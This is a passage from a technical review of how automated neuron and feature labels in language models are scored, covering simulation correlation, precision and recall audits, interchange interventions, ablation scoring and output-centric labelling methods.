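But the correlation would not have turned negative. With 300 labels, the 95 percent confidence interval around −0.1 runs from about −0.21 to 0.01, which excludes 0.19. Either F1 and simulation scores are less closely related than EleutherAI's two kinds of score, or the relationship flattens out at high scores. Among labels that already score 0.8, the simulation score doesn't help to pick out the most accurate. The audit measured F1 only for this top group, so it doesn't establish that a label scoring 0.9 is no better than one scoring 0.2.

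### How a half-wrong label can score perfectly

The narrow range affects only how the 300 labels rank against each other, so it doesn't explain how labels with such high scores could have an average precision of 0.64. Huang and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If a tester writes equal numbers of sentences about the two years, the neuron activates on half of them, so the label's precision is 0.50.

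Of the ten excerpts that determine the simulation score, the five with the top activations all contain "2000", and a simulator with this label correctly predicts a spike there. The error can lower the score only if "2001" also turns up. If a share p of the excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that the random excerpts include one is about 0.5 percent. In the other 99.5 percent of draws, the random excerpts don't reveal the mistake, and a label that is wrong about half of what it covers can score a perfect 1.

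Even if the excerpts included one instance of the error, the score would drop only slightly. Suppose each of the ten excerpts has 64 tokens, each top excerpt has one spike, and all real and predicted spikes are the same size. One false spike on "2001" would lower the score only to 0.91, and it would take three false spikes to bring the score below 0.8.

The example somewhat favors the argument, because the calculation leaves out the top five excerpts, which might well expose the error. Years tend to appear together, so an excerpt that mentions 2000 is much more likely than a random one to mention 2001. The calculation fits other mistakes better. For example, the neuron labeled "verbs related to movement or running out of something" activates on "run to the store" but not on "evade capture", and there is no particular reason for "evade" to appear near "run to the store".

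Drawing more random excerpts would help, but a tester would need about 3,000 of them to have a 95 percent chance of seeing "2001" at least once. Doing this for all 307,200 neurons would mean simulating about 59 billion tokens. The audit avoids this by having a language model write sentences from the label, which guarantees that the doubtful cases appear. Huang and colleagues therefore consider their test more reliable than the simulation score, as long as the test sentences can expose both types of error.

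Bai and Ma, citing OpenAI's paper, treat scores from sets with many top excerpts as a check that the neuron behaves consistently with its label, and scores from random excerpts as a check that it stays inactive on irrelevant text.

Bai and Ma's results show that the choice of excerpts can change a conclusion. They compared a standard twelve-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture to CRATE, a model they built to have sparser activations. With top-and-random sampling, the two were nearly tied, at 0.063 for the standard model and 0.068 for CRATE. With random excerpts only, CRATE scored almost twice as high, at 0.051 against 0.027. Bai and Ma attribute the larger gap to CRATE's neurons activating less on irrelevant tokens.

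### Why recall was the lower figure

EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall. For a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a simulator given the broad label "stop" could predict a spike on every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation. If so, labels selected for high simulation scores should have good recall and poor precision, but the audit found a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.64.

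The results differ because the two tests count different activations. Under top-and-random sampling, a label scores higher for covering the neuron's strongest activations, while the audit's recall includes every activation above zero, however weak.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on each of ten color words, 0.5 on each of ten place names, and 0 on another 620 tokens. Its label is "colors", so the simulator predicts 10 on each color word and 0 everywhere else. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.998, but the label covers only ten of the 20 tokens that activate the neuron, so its recall is 0.50. Missing the place names barely lowers the score because correlation depends on squared distances from the mean, and a token with an activation of 8 contributes hundreds of times as much as one with 0.5.

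This gap is more likely because GPT-4 wrote the labels from the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. Later work on image models suggests that labels written this way are too narrow. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) observes that most human evaluations check only whether a label matches a neuron's top activations, and it compares several labeling methods by correlation instead. The best method, Linear Explanations, was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations. Two recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to less consistent label quality and to overly specific labels, which come from focusing on the most activating images.

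The same label can be both too broad and too narrow. "Color-related words" is too broad because it includes "magenta", which doesn't activate its neuron, and too narrow because the neuron also activates in a sentence about a woman who opened a bakery. A small top-and-random sample is unlikely to contain "magenta", and if the activation in the bakery sentence is weak, missing others like it barely lowers the label's simulation score. High simulation scores therefore don't guarantee high recall, though the difference between 0.64 and 0.50 shouldn't be given much weight on its own, because the audit's recall depends on how many corpus sentences the team included.

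### Two tests for scoring methods

The argument about "2000" and "2001" shows that top-and-random scores can miss an error. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often this happens and how often the other scoring methods they compared fail. They started with a correct label, made it worse, and checked whether its score fell.

Both tests represent a label as a list with a one for each input that fits and a zero for each that doesn't. The missing labels test replaces about half of the ones, chosen at random, with zeros, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test changes randomly chosen zeros to ones until about twice as many inputs fit, which makes the label too broad. A scoring method detects the change for a given neuron if the expected score drops by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, it has to detect both kinds of damage for more than 90 percent of neurons.

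In an ideal case, a neuron activates on ten of 1,000 inputs and its label fits exactly those ten. If the label is changed to fit only five of them, recall falls to 0.5, but precision stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on missed activations. If the label instead fits all ten plus ten other inputs, precision falls to 0.5, but recall stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on false positives. In both cases, F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and correlation over all 1,000 inputs falls to about 0.70.

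Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on simulated neurons like this one and on real units from image and language models. The table gives the results for the real units. The last column shows how well each method separated correct labels from wrong ones on neurons whose function is known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. A perfect score is 1, and chance is near 0.

| Scoring method | Notices missing labels | Notices extra labels | Neurons of known function |
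|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

With uniform sampling, correlation detected extra labels for 99.9 percent of neurons and was the best of all the methods on neurons of known function. With top-and-random sampling, it detected them for only 60.3 percent and did about as badly as recall on the known neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues expected it to resemble recall, because half of the top-and-random inputs come from the neuron's strongest activations, and recall uses only inputs that activate the neuron. They also use this resemblance to explain why labels with high simulation scores had low F1 in the audit. The resemblance accounts well for the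 low precision, because it favors broad labels. But that bias alone would lead to high recall, so the low recall needs the separate explanation about weak activations.

The only methods to pass both tests were F1, correlation with uniform sampling, cosine similarity, and two others related to precision and recall. Balanced accuracy, which EleutherAI used for its detection test, missed extra labels nearly half the time.

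Most of the failures involved neurons that rarely activate. In the simulations, every method except recall detected extra labels when the neuron activated on more than 10 percent of inputs. For rarer neurons, the failing methods scored the correct label and the overly broad one nearly the same. The reason is the same as in the "2000 and 2001" example. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random ones. If a neuron activates on 10 percent of inputs, a label twice as broad covers about another 10 percent, and the chance that at least one of these extra inputs is among the 25 random ones is 93 percent. If the neuron activates on 0.1 percent, the chance is 2.5 percent.

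A real label that is too broad usually covers related things rather than random ones. For example, a neuron that activates only on dogs might be labeled "animals". Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories of this kind and got essentially the same results.

The exact percentages don't apply to OpenAI's scores, because the percentages are averages over several models, many of them image models, and OpenAI's score compares individual tokens rather than whole inputs. The top-and-random version also used far fewer inputs than the uniform version, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.66 includes the effect of a smaller sample. But a small random sample wouldn't have solved the problem, because a neuron that rarely activates might not activate in it at all.

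### What comes from sampling and what comes from correlation

These results suggest that the tolerance for broad labels comes from the choice of excerpts and not from correlation. Some algebra supports this. If a neuron rarely activates, and both its activations and the simulated ones are all-or-nothing, the correlation over a large random sample is close to

√(precision × recall)

The label "2000 and 2001" has a recall of 1 and, if the two years are equally common, a precision of 0.50. Its correlation would be about 0.71 on a large random sample, but the same formula would usually give it a score of 1 on small top-and-random samples.

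With the audit's average precision and recall, the expression gives √(0.64 × 0.50), or about 0.57, close to the mean F1 of 0.56. Correlation and F1 can therefore be close when they use the same inputs and treat all activations alike. The 0.57 is not an estimate of what the 300 labels would score on a large random sample, because the audit's sentences aren't a random sample and real activations vary in strength.

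Even with uniform sampling, correlation and the audit would disagree about weak activations. In the color neuron example, the correlation was 0.998 because the place names had activations of only 0.5, and a larger sample with the same proportions would give the same result. Correlation weights activations by their strength, while the audit counts all positive activations equally. Which measure is better depends on the use. Someone looking for text that strongly activates a neuron can probably ignore weak activations, but someone planning to switch the neuron off can't assume that weak activations have no effect.

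### Problems with generated test data

Oikarinen and colleagues also criticize tests that compare inputs generated from the label with inputs from an ordinary dataset and count every dataset input as not fitting the label, even though some do.

Suppose a neuron activates on all dogs and nothing else. A tester generates ten pictures of dogs and adds 1,000 ordinary pictures, 50 of which also show dogs. The neuron activates on 60 pictures, but the test counts only the ten generated ones as fitting the label. The label is perfect, but its measured recall is 10/60, or 0.17, and its F1 is 0.29.

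To avoid giving good labels low scores in this way, many of these tests use measures that missing labels hardly affect, such as the difference in mean activation. But these measures also fail to give low scores to labels that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron activates on dogs, and a tester generates ten pictures of poodles to test the label "poodles". The neuron would activate on all ten, so a test based on precision would rate "poodles" as highly as "dogs". Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on generated data alone.

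They say one of the best remedies is the audit's design, which uses generated sentences only to measure precision. They also suggest having people judge the inputs used for recall, or having a second model check every input, including the ordinary ones, against the label.

This evidence supports the general design but doesn't confirm the audit's F1 of 0.56. The audit's F1 depends on how the team mixed two sets of inputs, whereas F1 in the missing and extra labels tests came from a single set.

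### A rule that ignores the label

If half of the scoring excerpts come from a neuron's strongest activations, a prediction can get part of its score just by identifying those excerpts. Chen tested this on OpenAI's released scoring data for 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For every neuron, the file lists the five top-activating excerpts before the random ones. Chen's rule ignores the label and the text, and predicts an activation of 1 on every token in the first five excerpts and 0 on every other token.

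The rule's average correlation with the real activations was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations, which used the labels. The rule scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

GPT-4 could not have used this shortcut, because it didn't see the order of the excerpts. The comparison shows how high a score is possible without any information about which tokens activate the neuron. Chen describes the rule as post hoc, chosen after looking at the data, so it may look better than it would on fresh data. But the reason it works is clear, since OpenAI selected the first five excerpts for their strong activations.

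One correlation can combine two kinds of success, as the example below shows. Each of the two excerpts has three tokens, and the neuron activates only on the last token of excerpt A.

| | Excerpt A | Excerpt B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | |
| Prediction with the right excerpt | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.45 |
| Prediction with the right position | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 6 | 0.63 |

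The prediction "2, 2, 2" identifies the active excerpt but not the token. The prediction in the last row finds the right token in excerpt A but wrongly predicts the same spike in excerpt B. Chen separates these contributions with an identity that holds for any set of excerpts:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here, r_w is the correlation between real and simulated activations within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average from each set of activations, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' real and simulated averages. η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations. The first term of the formula is therefore the part of the score that comes from picking out tokens within an excerpt, and the second is the part that comes from picking out excerpts.

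In the example, η² is 0.2. The prediction "2, 2, 2" varies only between excerpts, so η̂ is 1, the first half is zero, and the score is √0.2, or 0.45. The prediction in the last row has the same average for both excerpts, so η̂ is zero and its entire score of 0.63 comes from variation within excerpts.

A prediction that is constant within each excerpt therefore can't score higher than η, and it reaches η only if it uses each excerpt's true average activation. For the 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288, so predicting these true averages, without distinguishing between tokens in the same excerpt, would have scored well above GPT-4's 0.160.

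Vague labels can also earn credit because they help to distinguish the top excerpts from the random ones. If a neuron activates on a few words in sports reports, the label "text about sport" might lead a simulator to predict moderate activations throughout those excerpts, even though the label doesn't identify the words.

Most of GPT-4's modest published score appears to reflect real information about tokens rather than differences between excerpts. Its average within-excerpt correlation was 0.143, its average between-excerpt correlation was 0.270, and its average η̂ was 0.296. Putting these averages into the formula gives about 0.13 from within excerpts and 0.02 from between them. The sum is slightly below the actual score of 0.160 because a product of averages differs from an average of products.

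The shortcut is also unlikely to explain the high scores of the audit's 300 labels. If their values of η and η̂ were near the averages for the 400 neurons, identifying the right excerpts could add at most about 0.09 to a score, and the rest of a score of 0.8 would have to come from within excerpts. Chen doesn't give separate figures for high-scoring neurons, whose η could be higher. For now, the finding is a stronger warning about average or low scores than about scores of 0.8. For example, if a label scores 0.2, a rule that ignores the label may score higher.

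The split also matters when comparing simulators. Chen ran a commercial model called Jev on the same labels and excerpts, and it averaged 0.197, which is 0.037 more than GPT-4. Its average fell to 0.017 when Chen gave it other neurons' labels, so it was using the labels. But about 0.027 of its lead came from between excerpts, so the lead is weak evidence about which model is better at finding the tokens that activate a neuron.

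### Similar shortcuts in newer tests

Chen found a stronger shortcut in some of Neuronpedia's stored results for fuzzing, the test in which a model judges whether the marked tokens should activate a feature. For 500 features from GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia had cut the activating excerpts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation. The strongest token was at the center of 91 percent of these excerpts. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the center token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that used the labels.

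Neuronpedia didn't store which tokens it had marked, so the rule's score of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen rebuilt from the program's code. Chen had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880. Chen also found little sign that the language models followed the shortcut, but the rule and the correct answer disagreed on only 16 items per model.

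A shortcut can raise scores without changing which labels score highest. Chen tested this by having Jev simulate 49 features on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on new excerpts with the strongest token in a random position. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331 on the new excerpts, perhaps partly because they were also longer and included a larger share of random text. The features' rankings on the two sets had a correlation of 0.732. The test didn't show that the shortcut had changed the order, but with only 49 features and one simulator, it could have missed a modest change.

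Chen's paper is a single-author preprint dated October 30, 2026. Chen lists an affiliation with Dimension Gate and declares no affiliation with or funding from TypeSafe AI, the company that makes Jev. Chen also discloses that AI assistants helped write some of the code and draft the proofs, and that a separate AI pass checked the proofs. Others can easily check the main result for GPT-2 XL, since it needs only OpenAI's public files and a rule that marks the first five excerpts. Chen recommends publishing every simulation score together with the correlation within excerpts and the best score from a rule that ignores the label.

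## Swapping activations to test whether a labelled neuron affects output

Precision and recall measure how well a neuron's label matches its activations, but not whether those activations affect the model's output. For example, a neuron could activate on every year mentioned in a text and on nothing else, without affecting the rest of the model. The label "years" would have a precision and recall of 1, even though switching the neuron off would not change the output.

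This can happen because a neuron affects the output only through its outgoing weights. The model multiplies the activation by those weights and adds the results to a running total that later layers use. If the weights are small, or if later layers respond to other parts of the total, the activation makes little difference. Huang and colleagues describe the information in such a neuron as encoded but not used, a distinction they take from Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov. The distinction matters most for model editing, since changing a neuron that the model doesn't use won't change its behavior.

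The second half of the audit therefore treated each label as a claim that its neurons are causal mediators of the concept. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) defines a mediator as an intermediate step between an input, the cause, and an output, its effect.

### The interchange intervention

An interchange intervention copies a neuron's activation from one sentence into the model's processing of another. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The year after Y is", for a neuron labeled "years":

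1. Run the source sentence, "The year after 2000 is", which the model should continue with "2001". Record the neuron's activation on "2000".
2. Run the base sentence, "The year after 2023 is", which the model should continue with "2024".
3. Run the base sentence again, but replace the neuron's activation on "2023" with the recorded value. The model computes everything else as usual.
4. Check the next token. If it is "2001", the output has followed the source, so the neuron carries the year in a form that the model uses.

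If the model still outputs "2024", the swap has failed. An output of "2010" also counts as a failure, although it shows that the neuron has some effect.

Write b for the base, s for the source and a(s) for the neuron's activation on the source. The claim is that, for every pair,

output(b, with a set to a(s)) = output(s)

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of pairs in which the output follows the source. If this happens in 64 of 256 pairs, IIA is 25 percent. The same measure works for a group of neurons if all their activations are copied at once.

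A version of IIA called IIA@K compares ways of choosing the group of neurons. Each method ranks the neurons in a layer by how likely they are to represent the concept, and the tester swaps the activations of the top K percent. A GPT-2 XL layer has 6,400 neurons, so K = 1 means swapping 64. A method that finds the important neurons should reach a high IIA at a small K.

### The audit's tasks

The year prompt is only an example. For the test, Huang and colleagues chose six concepts that together cover about 80,000 labels, or 27 percent of the total, and wrote two tasks for each concept.

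| Concept | Share of labels | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Unit conversion; numerical comparison |
| Verbs | 9% | Verb tense; transitive or intransitive |
| Locations | 4% | Capital of a country; city of a landmark |
| Names of people | 1% | Gender agreement; position held |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Verb tense; next day |
| Plural inflection | 0.1% | Subject-verb agreement; noun-pronoun agreement |

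The team used two tasks per concept so that a label that failed on one could still succeed on the other, since neurons with the same vague label may have different functions. For each task, they took at least 30 strings that fit the concept, such as names of countries, and checked that GPT-2 XL completed the prompt correctly with all of them. Otherwise, a failed swap might only mean that the model couldn't do the task. They then randomly paired the prompts to make 256 base-source combinations.

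In layers 1 to 24, they swapped activations on the string itself, such as "Canada" in "The capital of Canada is". In later layers, they swapped them on the last token of the prompt, because the model has usually moved the relevant information there by then.

The audit compared three ways of choosing neurons: from GPT-4's labels ranked by score, at random, and from measured activations. The last method picked neurons with high activations on tokens for the concept and low activations on the other tokens in the test inputs.

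The random choice is needed because a swap can count as a success without changing the output. In the gender task, the model continues "Alice didn't come because" with "she". If the source name is also a woman's, the required output after the swap is still "she". The paper doesn't mention removing such pairs, so a raw IIA for this task would be hard to interpret, but the problem affects all three methods equally.

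### Labels did about as well as chance

On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels had about the same effect as random neurons. The exception was numbers, where they had more effect than random neurons but far less than neurons chosen by measured activations. Huang and colleagues conclude that someone using the labels to decide which weights to edit would do about as well picking neurons at random. They call this worrying but not surprising, given the labels' low precision and recall.

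Neurons chosen by measured activation did far better on every task. In the first layer, the top 20 percent accounted for 80 percent of the causal effect. This supports the method by showing that swaps can change the output when they involve the right neurons. The comparison with the labels isn't entirely fair, though, because these neurons were chosen using activations on the test inputs, which the labels' author never saw.

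The comparison with random neurons is also weaker for rare concepts. If the labels about plural inflection were spread evenly over the 48 layers, each layer would have about six. Even at K = 1, most of the 64 neurons would then have labels about something else, so we should expect a result close to chance. Time expressions have the same problem, with about 19 labels per layer. But verbs average more than 500 labels per layer and locations about 250, and choosing neurons by label didn't beat choosing them at random there either.

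Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the output as required. They point out that success on even one task would have been strong evidence for a label, while each failure is only weak evidence against it, because another task might have worked.

### What a failed swap means

One reply is that the audit tested a claim OpenAI never made, since its labels describe only what activates a neuron. On this view, the failed swaps don't make any label false, though they limit what the labels can be used for.

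To pass the swap test, a neuron labelled "years" must also respond differently to different years, which its label doesn't imply. Both sentences in a pair contain a string that fits the concept, so the output can change only if the neuron has different activations on the two strings. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every year and 0 on everything else. Copying its value from "2000" to "2023" replaces 3 with 3, so the neuron is certain to fail the test, even though it detects years perfectly and the model may rely on it to recognize that a number is a year. Swapping in its activation from a sentence such as "The year after college is" would show whether the neuron affects the output. Huang and colleagues mention fillers like "college" when they define the method, but they describe drawing their test strings from within the concept.

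A third possibility is that the model spreads each concept over many neurons, so that no single one can redirect the output. The audit's results support this. Swapping all the neurons in the first layer had strong effects, and in the middle and later layers, effects appeared only when the team swapped several consecutive layers together. Even in the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that produced most of the effect number 1,280. Huang and colleagues take this to suggest that individual neurons are the wrong unit for studying causal effects.

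Other parts of the model may also compensate for a change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when they disabled one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, another layer compensated. If something similar happens with neurons, a swap could fail to change the output even though the model normally uses the neuron. But disabling a layer is a much larger change than replacing one activation with another realistic value, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to swaps.

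These replies explain the results for single neurons well, but not the result for groups. The neurons chosen by measured activation were also individual detectors in a model that spreads its concepts across many neurons, yet swapping their activations as a group changed the output. Choosing neurons by label mostly missed the ones that affected the output.

### OpenAI's ablation score

OpenAI did have a test that involved the model's output: ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht describe as the "gold standard" in its work. It measures how much the model's next-token predictions change when simulated activations replace the real ones. The score is

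1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

m(x) is the model's normal set of next-token probabilities on text x. The numerator replaces neuron n's activations with the simulated activations s(x), and the denominator replaces them with the neuron's average activation, μ. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. It is averaged here over the tokens in each text, and E is the average over texts.

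Suppose that fixing the neuron at its average shifts the predictions by 0.010, and using the activations simulated from the label shifts them by 0.004. The score is 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6, because the simulated activations avoid 60 percent of the shift caused by fixing the neuron at its average. A perfect simulation scores 1, a label no better than the average scores 0, and a worse label scores below 0.

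Unlike correlation or the audit's precision and recall, ablation scoring can give more weight to activations that affect the output. However, it doesn't test whether a neuron matters. The score is a ratio, so a neuron with a tiny effect can score as high as one with a large effect, and if the neuron has no effect, the formula divides zero by zero. Ablation scoring also doesn't test whether the label describes the effect. The label "full stops" could score 1 whether the neuron helps the model capitalize the next word or count sentences.

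*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) later applied simulation to image models and reported ablation scores more than three times as high for its own labels as for existing ones. In a related test on a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9b, EleutherAI measured how many of the active features must be identified correctly to recover the model's performance.

### Labels for what a neuron does

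If labels written from inputs are a poor guide to effects, researchers can write labels from the effects instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. Atticus Geiger worked on both this paper and the audit.

Their first method, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It takes a neuron's outgoing weights, v, and converts them into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

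w = W × LayerNorm(v)

The model uses the matrix W to turn its final hidden state into next-token scores, and LayerNorm rescales that state just before this step. The neuron makes tokens with the highest scores in w more likely and those with the lowest scores less likely. GPT-4o mini receives the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a label.

The second method, TokenChange, directly measures the neuron's effect on output. It runs the model on 32 short random texts, fixes the neuron at a high activation, and records which tokens' scores change most. This takes more computation than VocabProj, but far less than searching a large corpus for a neuron's strongest activations.

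A blog version of the work, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gives an example from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2 2B. One feature activates most on words like "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", so a label based on inputs would describe events. The feature promotes the tokens "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The two lists suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day".

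Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five neutral ones, and the label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, they fixed the unit at high activations while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two other units chosen at random. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

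The table gives the percentage of labels that passed. The 2,560 neurons come from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, and the features come from autoencoders trained on the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B.

| Source of label | Neurons, input test | Neurons, output test | Features, input test | Features, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating text | 85.6 | 36.9 | 56.6 | 49.2 |
| VocabProj | 71.2 | 45.8 | 50.1 | 56.5 |
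| TokenChange | 74.0 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 54.9 |
| All three labels joined | 84.9 | 44.6 | 57.7 | 66.9 |

For neurons, labels written from the most activating text passed the output test 36.9 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 1.9 points, which is barely better than guessing. The same labels did best of the four on the input test. Choosing the best of several such labels by simulation score raised the input result to 89.8 percent but the output result only to 39.0 percent, so better descriptions of what activates a neuron were only slightly better at describing its effect on output.

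The neurons' high pass rate on the input test is weaker evidence for their labels than it looks, because a label passes if one average is even slightly higher than the other. An irrelevant label would therefore pass about half the time. Autoencoder features are often exactly zero, so both averages can be zero, in which case the label fails. This probably explains some of the difference in pass rates between neurons and features.

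Joining the three labels gave the best output result for features. For neurons, it kept nearly all of the input accuracy and most of the gain on outputs, but VocabProj alone did about as well on the output test. More than half of the labels still failed that test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy, and say their methods may work less well for effects that are hard to express in words, such as those that depend on a token's position.

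They also compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 autoencoder features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23 percent, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13 percent, the labels had no clear connection.

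Labels based on a feature's outputs can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features, which had never activated on the text used to study them, and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62 percent of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9 percent of those in the MLP layers. In most successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

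Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several input-based scores correlated negatively with a score based on intervening on the feature. OpenAI found that correlation scoring was a reasonable substitute for ablation scoring. Both findings can hold because a label can score well on ablation just by predicting activations accurately, whereas the intervention score depends on whether the label fits the feature's effects.

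The output test is also easier to pass than the audit's swaps. It holds a neuron at an extreme value on every token, and any recognizable change in the text counts, while an interchange intervention uses an activation from a real sentence and must produce one particular answer. A neuron's effect could therefore match its VocabProj label even if swapping its activation can't change "2024" to "2001".

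## Sample sizes, controls and repeatability

The audit measured each label's precision on only about 20 sentences. If 13 of them activated the neuron, another 20 from the same prompt might have given 11 or 15. To judge whether such a figure is reliable, a reader needs to know how many sentences the tester used, where they came from, what a wrong label would have scored, and whether a second run gives a similar result.

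### Sampling error

If a tester draws n independent sentences and measures a precision of p, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a precision of 0.64 and 20 sentences, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 20), or 0.21, so the true precision could plausibly be between 0.43 and 0.85. Halving the margin takes four times as many sentences. A tester needs about 90 for a margin of 0.10 and about 350 for 0.05.

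The formula fails for perfect scores. It gives a margin of zero if all 20 sentences activate the neuron, but a label with a true precision of 0.86 would get a perfect score about one time in 20. Picking out the highest-scoring labels also tends to overstate their precision. If all 300 labels in the audit had a true precision of exactly 0.64, about three of them would score 0.90 or more by chance.

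The average over 300 labels is much more certain. Its margin depends on how much the labels differ from each other, which Huang and colleagues don't report, but it must be between 0.012 and 0.054. It is 0.012 if every label has the same true precision, so that the 6,000 sentences act as one large sample, and 0.054 if each label is either always right or always wrong, which leaves only 300 independent observations. Even with the larger margin, a measured average of 0.64 would be too low to explain by chance alone if the true average were 0.80.

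The audit found higher precision for labels about form than for the rest (0.78 against 0.62), but only about 40 labels were about form. Assuming that precision typically varies by 0.3 from label to label, the margin of error on the 0.16 gap is about 0.10, so the gap is probably real but could be as small as 0.06. A similar calculation isn't possible for the recall of 0.50 because the paper doesn't give the number of corpus strings per neuron.

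These margins cover only random sampling error. If GPT-3.5 tends to write motivational advice, 6,000 of its sentences give a precise estimate for that kind of text, but the estimate may not hold for other text.

### Base rates

The mix of contexts in a test set can change precision by more than sampling error does. Suppose the "days of the week" neuron activates on 90 percent of day names that follow "on" and 30 percent of other day names. The table applies these invented rates to three sets of text.

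| Test set | Day names after "on" | Other day names | Activations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 10 | 10 | 9 + 3 | 0.60 |
| Natural text | 250 | 750 | 225 + 225 | 0.45 |
| Meeting invitations | 800 | 200 | 720 + 60 | 0.78 |

The neuron and the label are the same in every row, and a larger sample wouldn't remove the differences between the figures. A tester can report precision separately for each context so that readers can weight the results by how common each context is in their own text, as in 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.45.

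Recall also depends on how common the labeled concept is. Let π be the share of words that fit the label, t the share of those words that activate the neuron, and f the share of all other words that activate it. Precision is simply t, but

recall = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If a neuron activates on 64% of the words that fit its label (t = 0.64) and 2% of the words that don't (f = 0.02), recall is 0.97 on a test set where half of the words fit. In natural text where one word in 1,000 fits, recall is 0.03, because the other 999 words produce most of the activations even at a 2% rate. A threshold of zero makes this worse, since f then includes every slight activation. Papers that treat the neuron as a detector of the concept swap the terms "precision" and "recall", so the same drop appears there as low precision.

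### Controls

It is hard to interpret a label's score without knowing what score a wrong label would get. The audit pairs labels with neurons at random, which provides one baseline, though an easy one to beat.

Shuffling the labels among neurons tests the judge. The tester keeps the words that activated each neuron but asks the judge whether they fit another neuron's label. GPT-3.5 accepted five of the color neuron's 20 words as "color-related words". If it also accepted four of them as "days of the week", most of the measured recall would come from the judge's leniency. Repeating the shuffle shows how high a wrong label can score. With 99 shuffles, a label that is no better than the shuffled ones has only a 1 percent chance of beating them all. A harder version uses labels from neurons whose labels are similar, such as "adjectives" for the color neuron. Chen's rule, which predicts activations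 without any label, is another control and shows how much of a score comes from the choice of excerpts.

If the same model writes a label and judges it, it may interpret a vague phrase the same way both times, making the label look more exact than it is. Using a different model as the judge guards against this. The audit used GPT-3.5 to test GPT-4's labels, but both models came from OpenAI, so they may still interpret some vague phrases the same way.

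*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence on whether judges give their own labels higher scores. In it, Google's Gemini Flash scored its own labels and labels from GPT-4o mini. The average simulation score was slightly higher for GPT-4o mini's labels, at 0.753 against 0.740 in one model and 0.709 against 0.672 in another. The scores therefore show no bias toward Gemini Flash's own labels, though it could have scored both sets too high.

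People also need to check the judge. Huang and colleagues checked their test sentences by hand, but they don't say whether the checkers could see the neuron's activations. A checker who knows that a sentence failed to activate the neuron may be quicker to call it ambiguous and drop it.

The type of error matters as well as the number. If a judge gets 10 percent of words wrong at random, measured recall is 0.10 + 0.80 × true recall. A true recall of 0.25 becomes 0.30 and 0.90 becomes 0.82, but a true average of 0.50 doesn't change. A judge that wrongly accepts words more often than it wrongly rejects them would raise that average, so a human check should count the two types of error separately.

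### Repeating the scoring

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether automated scores stay the same when someone repeats the procedure. They studied learned features of sparse autoencoders, not neurons, in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- the corpus (general web text from two sources, Wikipedia, or computer code)
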